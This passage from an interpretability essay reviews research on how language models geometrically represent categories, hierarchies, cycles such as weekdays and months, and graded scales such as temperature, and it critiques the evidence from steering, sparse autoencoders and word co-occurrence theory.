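Park and colleagues also calculated how steering from *plant* to *animal* changes the log-odds between words. The log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, while those of a reptile against a mammal changed by only −0.06. They could calculate this from the output vectors alone, so it measures the same geometry again and does not independently test behaviour. Individual reptile and mammal pairs changed by about 1.2 in either direction, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. A random direction in a whitened space would change the log-odds of random pairs by about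 1.4, so the steering is no more precise for individual pairs than a random direction.

#### Random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which found near-perpendicular vectors for nonsense categories, also explains why they occur. If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then satisfies the theory. The paper's example groups six letters into "bleggs" and "rubes" and divides the bleggs further. It uses sums as category vectors. One of the theory's relations fails for sums, but all of them hold for averages. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, but many pairs will be nearly perpendicular.

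Simplices are even easier to get by chance. Three random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a triangle, which is a simplex, so the nonsense categories formed simplices too. A simplex is therefore weak evidence that a model represents categories as mutually exclusive. A real test would have to show that the model can raise the probability of one category without changing the relative odds of the others.

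The critique's emotion example also needs some caution. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, lists *displeasure* and *disdain* under both anger and disgust. Anger and disgust are not exclusive categories, so the argument for simplices doesn't apply to them.

### Circles for days and months

A set of categories can also have an order that returns to its start. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several coordinates is more than a collection of simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

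- **Independence.** Knowing a gives no information about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be roughly like this.
- **No co-occurrence.** The two parts are never active together. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own coordinate.

If neither condition holds for any rotation, the feature is irreducible. Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. For independence, they try many rotations and find the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For co-occurrence, they find the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information at every rotation and few points in any band.

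These tests could also help decide whether emotion is better described by positive and negative dimensions or by intensity and balance. If positive and negative emotion are independent, or never occur together, the plane splits into those two one-sided dimensions. Intensity and balance would not count as separate dimensions, because the balance can never exceed the intensity.

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then rebuilding hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, which the researchers scored by combining two measures. The months fell to 105th when they combined the measures differently. The circle usually appeared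 in the second and third principal components. The first component measured the strength of the representation, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

#### Whether models use the circles

Engels and colleagues gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, although it also represents weekdays and months in circles. A circular layout therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

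In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

They then moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of it to the average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one for the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

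The fitted map is weak evidence for the circular order itself. If the seven days had perpendicular vectors, with no order, a linear map could still place them around a circle in any sequence. Using only five components makes this harder, but still allows an approximate fit. The plane from the sparse autoencoder is more convincing, because the researchers found it without fitting a circle to the days. In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in that plane favoured the new answer by 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the fitted map. In layer 6, intervening in the plane favoured it by 2.32 logits, while the map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

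#### Two coordinates for one quality

A circle needs two coordinates, but they don't represent two subdimensions, because a day's position in the week depends on both. If Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday and Friday both have a first coordinate of −0.90. This coordinate looks like a two-sided axis from Monday to the end of the working week only because of how the circle is rotated. Another rotation would put Tuesday at (1, 0). Changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed usually gives a point off the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

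Opposites can also lie on a circle. On a circle of months, January and July are at opposite ends of an axis that could track winter and summer. This axis wouldn't distinguish spring from autumn, because April and October would both fall at zero, just as *table* and *bittersweet* do on an axis from negative to positive emotion.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

A circle suggests that a model could represent positions between two days, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that "very late" moved a day's representation towards the next day and "very early" moved it towards the previous one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

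Gupta and colleagues then moved the hidden state for a weekday around the ring at layer 2 and measured the change in the model's output. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The regions where it changed little extended inward and outward from the seven days, like spokes. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the hidden states clustered around the days, with empty space between the clusters. Sentences that expressed uncertainty, such as one about a flight that leaves "usually" on one day and "sometimes" on another, mainly moved the state along the spokes.

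The weekday circle is therefore probably seven categories in cyclic order, at least in early layers. Steering near the output gave smoother changes, perhaps because late layers represent word probabilities, which a model can blend even when the days themselves are distinct.

### Curves for qualities that vary by degree

Temperature and age vary continuously, so a continuous shape suits them better than it suits weekdays. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) put different ages, temperatures, days and colours into template sentences and mapped the hidden states in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Similar values lay close together on smooth, often curved shapes, which the researchers call manifolds. Colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Moving a hidden state from one value's average position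 to another's also changed the model's answers smoothly.

Temperature is the case most relevant to polarity, because *hot* and *cold* are graded opposites. If temperatures lie along a curve, *hot* and *cold* can still be its two ends, but mild temperatures lie off the straight line between them. An antonym axis can therefore capture the order of the temperatures but not the curve.

The bend may be useful because it lets a model predict the middle word on a scale. Suppose the output vectors for *cold*, *warm* and *hot* lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a single line. A context at position x on that line gives them scores of −x, 0 and x, so *warm* can never be the single most likely word. Moving the vector for *warm* off the line makes this possible. The same limit applies to sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ordinary latent can pick out a set of inputs exactly only if a flat boundary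 separates that set from all other inputs. A latent for *warm* alone is therefore impossible if *warm* lies directly between *cold* and *hot*.

#### Latents that tile a curve

Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways for a sparse autoencoder to represent a curve. It can use the same small group of latents for every value, with activations that change along the curve. Or it can tile the curve with latents that each cover one section, for example one for freezing temperatures and another for mild ones. These latents could look like subdimensions of temperature, although they cover different ranges of one continuous quality.

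How well small groups of latents capture a shape depends partly on how many latents are active at a time. On artificial data that mixed known shapes in 128 dimensions, about four worked best. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups, while with more, many redundant latents became active for each point. In language models, the researchers mostly found a mixture of shared and local latents, which they call dilution.

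When latents tile a curve, it is hard to find the curve by comparing their directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for groups of latents whose activations strongly predicted one another, including latents that were rarely active together. The latents for freezing and scorching temperatures might belong to one such group.

### Where the shapes come from

Word statistics may explain much of this geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from word2vec embeddings, which can be approximated from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together compared with chance. The table's main components become those of the embeddings, so a regular pattern in the table produces a regular shape in the embeddings.

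A small example shows how. Take four words and give each pair an invented similarity that depends only on how the words are related. On a scale or cycle, the similarity halves with each step. In the hierarchy it is 0.5 within a branch and 0.25 between branches, and among the unordered categories it is always 0.5. The largest component puts all four words on the same side and represents what they share. The other three are:

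| Arrangement | Example | Variance of the other components | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | *freezing, cool, warm, boiling* | 1.00, 0.54, 0.38 | Bent line |
| Cycle | *winter, spring, summer, autumn* | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | Circle |
| Hierarchy | *flower, tree, bird, fish* | 1.00, 0.50, 0.50 | A broad split, then two finer ones |
| Unordered categories | *piano, violin, flute, drum* | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Tetrahedron |

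The scale and the hierarchy both have a leading two-sided component with a variance of 1. On the scale, the words' positions are proportional to 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the hierarchy they are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1, with plants at one end and animals at the other. A two-sided component therefore doesn't establish that its ends are opposites. It helps to check whether the words are spread out between the ends or cluster at them.

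The scale's next component separates the extremes from the middle, bending the line into a curve. Emotional intensity separates strongly positive and negative words from neutral ones in the same way. Any ordered scale could therefore produce some of the V shape in maps of emotion, even if arousal is not a separate quality.

Nava and Wyart proved that the hierarchical pattern arises for regular trees in which words co-occur less the further apart they are. They confirmed that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet, then tested trees of 15 words. The leading components of word2vec embeddings and of Gemma-2B's output vectors both matched the predictions much better than they did with shuffled labels. Embeddings built from the theory alone also reproduced the near-perpendicular differences that Park and colleagues found. A model could therefore have this geometry without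 any special mechanism for hierarchies. However, the proof applies to word2vec and extends to Gemma only by analogy.

Nava and Wyart also summarise a related theory by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues, in which embeddings form smooth shapes such as circles or maps if co-occurrence depends on a continuous attribute, such as the season of a month or the location of a city. Simplices may have another source. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) links them to research on classification networks, where the final layer tends to place categories at the corners of a simplex. Later work extended that account to next-word prediction.

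Opposites pose a problem for the co-occurrence theory, because words such as *hot* and *cold* often appear together. If we raise the similarity between the example scale's two ends from 0.125 to 0.5, its similarity table becomes identical to the cycle's, and the line closes into a circle. Scales whose extremes often occur together should therefore bend more than others. Researchers could test this by comparing the curvature of many scales with how often their end words co-occur.

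### Testing the division on time

The evidence suggests a rough division in which graded opposites tend to lie along a line or curve, exclusive categories form separate corners or branches, and cyclic sequences form circles. Polarity is therefore only one of these kinds of relation, and a dimension as broad as time can contain all three. *Early* and *late* are graded opposites, holidays are categories, and months form a cycle.

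The rating-based study found groups for time spans, historical change, commemorative events and dynastic eras, but no axis from before to after. Most of these groups look like branches of a hierarchy, which fits the division. But the study's cut-off could have removed a before–after axis, since words for the distant past and the distant future can both relate closely to time.

Gupta and colleagues give clearer evidence that time has subdimensions. In sentences that named both an hour and a day, the main axis for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation among hours lay outside that plane. Moving the hidden state around the weekday ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event. Moving it along the part of the *late*–*early* difference outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day, which involves graded opposites,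 and day of the week, which is cyclic, therefore vary separately and have separate effects.

Years fit the division less neatly. They don't repeat, but Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century arranged around a circle in GPT-2. The circle could be a bent line whose ends come close together. If so, there should be a gap between 1999 and 1900, whereas on a true cycle 1999 would be as close to 1900 as to 1998.

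Dynasties would allow a similar test because they are mutually exclusive categories with known dates. If the hidden states for the Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties follow a curve in chronological order, the model represents the order of the dynasties, which the rating-based study treated as a single one-sided subdimension.
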